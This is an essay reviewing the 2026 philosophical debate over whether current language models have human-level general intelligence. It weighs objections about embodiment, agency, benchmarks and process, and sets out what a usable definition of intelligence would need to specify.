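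1. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer that they are intelligent from what they say and do and from the problems they solve.
2. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up.
3. Current language models provide more of this evidence than we normally ask of a person.
4. So, unless there is some relevant difference, we should draw the same conclusion about them.

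In Erika Johnson's description for the university, the comment sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any human reaches it.

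The evidence for the first tier includes a March 2025 study in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time. According to Johnson, they judged actual humans to be human much less often. If each interrogator had to choose between one machine and one person, they chose the person only 27 per cent of the time.

We would expect a result of 50 per cent, not 73, if the interrogators couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person. The higher result suggests that they noticed some difference and mistook it for a sign of humanity. The study is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could hold a convincing conversation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the people it beat. An actor can likewise seem more like a doctor than real doctors do without knowing more medicine.

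### Which human?

"Almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do" could mean the tasks that one person can do, or those that all people can do collectively. Chen and colleagues mean the first. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, a blog post that largely supports them, explains that if the standard were the combined abilities of all the best experts, no individual would meet it either. We don't expect every physicist to match Einstein or every biologist to match Darwin.

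This fits what Turing wanted. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) repeats a remark he is said to have made in 1943, that he was after only "a *mediocre* brain", like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. It also explains that philosophers mostly treated intelligence as something all human beings share until the Victorian scientist Francis Galton began ranking people by their mental powers. Turing's question of whether machines can think belongs to the tradition before Galton. If we ask the *Nature* question in the same sense, a model needn't be clever by human standards, and falling short of the best mathematicians doesn't count against it.

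Other critics want to compare machines with more than a single person. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats cooperation as the foundation of human intelligence. On this view, comparing a program with one person leaves out most of what matters. No individual could have built a hospital or sent people to the Moon, but we still call individuals intelligent, and we can compare a model with one of them as long as we don't conclude that the model matches humanity as a whole.

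These are disagreements about the comparison class. To resolve them, each side only needs to say whom it is comparing language models with, which requires no new discoveries about the models.

### How much each criterion counts

Many of the other objections name something that people have and language models lack, such as a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that people who think intelligence requires a body usually do so because they think an intelligent subject must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Hawking had a body and responded to such feedback all his life.

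Conner is right that Hawking is a poor example. But if feedback is what matters, a body may be only the usual way to get it. Duraisamy notes that current models can write a program, run it, find what went wrong and try again. The dispute is therefore about how much weight to give a body in itself and how much to give the feedback it normally provides.

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, finds the reply about bodies inconsistent. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it biased to include the human tasks that involve movement. Catching a ball or threading a needle takes a good deal of judgement, so answering that moving isn't a cognitive task would not be enough. They need to say which tasks count and why.

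Conner also suggests that a generally intelligent subject must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues deny this. They compare a language model with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately but only when asked. The comparison does little to settle the question, because we imagine the priestess as a person with goals of her own who chose to wait for questions. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues that when nobody has specified the task, a subject without goals of its own would have no way to decide what was worth doing.

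This is a better reason to value agency than to require it. A mathematician who worked only on problems her colleagues gave her would be odd, but we would hardly call her unintelligent. Another contributor adds that machines' lack of agency may be temporary, because companies avoid giving their products unpredictable goals, and researchers have already built experimental agents that set their own goals. So the disagreement is mostly about how much agency should count, but partly about what such systems can do.

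Language models also need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true, but most people would think the faster learner had more aptitude for chess, just as they would think Maya more intelligent than Oliver after finding out how long each took to learn algebra. The reply would satisfy someone who judges intelligence by present competence, but not Hand or Chollet.

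Finally, models make things up. Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and biases too, and often state them with confidence. Elisa Freschi replies at Daily Nous that models make completely different kinds of mistakes. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, strange mistakes don't show a lack of intelligence. But another reader objects more specifically that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a language model's errors are much harder to predict. Knowing what one doesn't know is plausibly a criterion for intelligence. Researchers can test how well a given model does this by comparing its confidence with how often it is right.

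### What the test results show

The best-known reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which the psychologist Gary Marcus published on his website as the long version of a short response in *Nature*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good test results are weak evidence of general intelligence because developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on close copies. They also cite medical research in which models stayed accurate when important information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a doctor could diagnose a fracture without seeing the X-ray, we would wonder what she was basing the diagnosis on.

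Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, cope badly with novelty, and depend on people to set tasks and correct errors. These are claims of fact, and some have dated quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, rose so fast during 2026 that it is now harder to say models can't handle new problems, even if preparation explains part of the rise.

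The same reply includes the argument that the proofs models have found for open problems in mathematics are less significant because they mostly recombine existing techniques. That may be accurate, but it's a weak objection, because Sloman counted combining old resources in new ways as part of flexibility, and human mathematicians do it constantly.

Their economic evidence is also indirect. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms make meaningful money from it. Both could be right even if AI is intelligent, because a firm can fail to profit from a brilliant employee by giving her the wrong work. Chen and colleagues treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not as part of it.

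Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse people who announce AGI of redefining the term. They say it originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including the pursuit of goals without supervision, citing Legg and Hutter. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the environment supplies the rewards, so an agent could get a high score without choosing its own goals. Their definition therefore supports requiring breadth better than it supports requiring unsupervised pursuit of goals.

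The most recent contribution, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), argues that rising scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing tests don't cover all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover more by scoring ten abilities, and on their definition GPT-5 was well short of AGI. The objection that tests are incomplete is sound, but we also call most people intelligent without having tested them on every requirement. Whether we may do the same for machines depends on what else we know about them.

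### How the answers come about

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour that is good enough evidence of intelligence in a person may not be good enough in a machine. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says that a good inference uses everything we know, including that another person has a normal human brain and probably isn't cheating with a phone. He compares this with judging fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make imitation fruit and that the shop might stock it.

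This is the best objection to the fourth step of the argument, because it identifies a relevant difference between machines and people. Like the judge who learned how the chess computer worked, Maudlin thinks that an unintelligent machine is much more likely than an unintelligent person to produce good answers. It follows that we should ask for more evidence from a machine, but not that no amount of good performance would be enough. Maudlin does believe that no amount would be enough, but for the same reason as Block, which is that a large enough list of replies would perform just as well.

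In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models also differ in how we can explain their behaviour. We have no explanation for people's intelligent behaviour other than intelligence, but we built language models and know that they use statistics to predict the next piece of text. He thinks this explains their behaviour without mentioning intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an article about the letter, he adds that a system isn't mysterious just because it is too complex to trace step by step.

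It isn't clear that the two explanations compete. If scientists one day traced everything a person said to signals between her brain cells, we wouldn't conclude that she had never been intelligent. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text also doesn't tell us what it does to predict well. Being able to add, for instance, helps a model predict the answer to a new sum. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". So he and Vannacci partly disagree about a fact, namely how much we know about what happens inside the models.

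In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that we already know enough about computers to conclude that they can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the shapes of symbols and not to their meanings. He compares them to stage magicians, who only simulate magic, however good the trick. He also objects that the *Nature* definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence, and that it can't distinguish real intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" can't distinguish it from pyrite.

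The complaint about circularity is fair, though a list of example tasks would partly answer it. The comparison with magic assumes what Feser needs to prove. We know that a conjuror isn't doing magic because real magic would break the laws of nature, and he uses only ordinary means. The comparison works only if we also know that intelligence can't arise from physical processes that respond to shapes. Feser believes this, but Chen and colleagues don't, and his analogy gives them no reason to change their minds.

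Some critics make a narrower claim about process. They say that language models can only *interpolate*, or fill gaps between examples, and can't *extrapolate* beyond them. If we know the average heights of children aged five and ten, we interpolate to estimate the height of a seven-year-old and extrapolate to estimate that of a fifteen-year-old. One contributor at Leiter Reports points out that this distinction stops being useful when examples have thousands of features. Suppose a new case has a 99 per cent chance of falling within the familiar range on any one feature. With 1,000 independent features, its chance of falling within the range on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so nearly every new case would count as extrapolation. The contributor thinks it more useful to look for the procedures that models follow internally, as researchers who trace circuits do.

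Such work could also help with a finding that Quattrociocchi and colleagues report. In one study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, the people tended to hold back, while the models answered confidently. Agreement in the easy cases had hidden this difference in how they judged. Researchers can investigate this dispute about process by comparing behaviour in cases where the two processes should give different results.

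### One system, several verdicts

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* comment, criticizes the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence more than the comment's answer. Human-level intelligence involves many intertwined abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. We can give more definite answers by considering each sense separately.

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example, because its results on ARC-AGI-3 include some detail about how it played. The accounts of intelligence give these verdicts:

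| Account | What matters | Verdict on Astra | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Doing an activity well, and being ready to correct mistakes | Intelligent at these games, since it revised its picture of a game as new obstacles appeared | How it does at other activities |
| Altman | Flexibility, transfer and similar criteria, and not acting automatically | Meets some of the criteria | Whether anything a program does is "automatic" in his sense |
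| Hand | Learning theory-intensive activities easily | Promising, since it needed about half as many moves as people | Whether it would learn law or medicine as easily, and retain what it learned |
| Chollet | Learning efficiently, given prior knowledge and experience | No score possible | How much relevant practice it had in training |
| Curry | Solving the problems that the judge values, better than most peers | Intelligent for some judges and not for others | Nothing, once we fix the judge's values and the peers |
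| Legg and Hutter | Success in all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Probably far above Deep Blue | Its score, which depends on the choice of reference machine |
| Block | Sensible responses that come from the right kind of processing | Not a mere list of replies | Whether its processing is rich enough |

None of these accounts clearly implies that Astra isn't intelligent, and only Ryle's and Curry's come close to implying that it is, each with a restriction. Anyone who says without qualification that Astra is or isn't intelligent is probably relying on one account in the table or mixing several.

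### What a definition must specify

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" doesn't define anything, because people differ so much and nobody has fixed the tasks or the resources. That is too strong for ordinary conversation, where we usually know what somebody means. It is a reasonable complaint about a definition that researchers, companies or governments intend to apply to machines. Such a definition needs to specify five things:

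- *The subject.* One contributor at Leiter Reports asks what the "it" is when we ask whether it is intelligent. It could be a model, a single conversation with that model, or a product that also includes search and memory. Duraisamy thinks that many of the largest recent improvements came from the software around the models.
- *The comparison class.* This could be a typical adult, a specialist, the best person at each task, or other programs.
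- *The range of tasks.* *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on what people can do isn't truly general. A definition can still use human tasks if it admits that this is a choice, and says whether physical tasks are among them.
- *Prior experience.* Chollet's point that developers can buy skill with training data, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) repeats, means that we need to know what the subject has practised. Where the developers won't say, the testers should use tasks that they couldn't have prepared for.
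- *The resources allowed.* These include time, attempts, tools, computing power and money. A contributor at Leiter Reports would compare a machine only with a person who uses as much energy and space, and likens the present practice to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight.

The last comparison is too strict, because an aeroplane burns far more fuel than a bird and still flies. Resources matter more when we ask how efficient a subject is than when we ask what it can do. The definition should state the resources in either case, so that nobody confuses the two questions.

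Here is a claim about Astra that covers all five. With its provider's memory settings and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels in a set of private puzzle games. The baseline came from members of the public who finished the games. Astra had probably not seen those games, but its developers knew the format. The run cost $18,817. Somebody could check all of this except the exact extent of Astra's preparation.

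Two people could accept the whole claim and still disagree about whether Astra is intelligent, because they give different weight to learning, breadth or independence, or because one of them cares how the moves came about. A definition should therefore also specify how much weight each of these qualities gets and whether the process behind the moves matters. If the process does matter, as Maudlin believes, the definition has to describe what kind of process would qualify and how we could detect it in a machine. Otherwise, no discovery about the machine's behaviour or internal workings could count in its favour.
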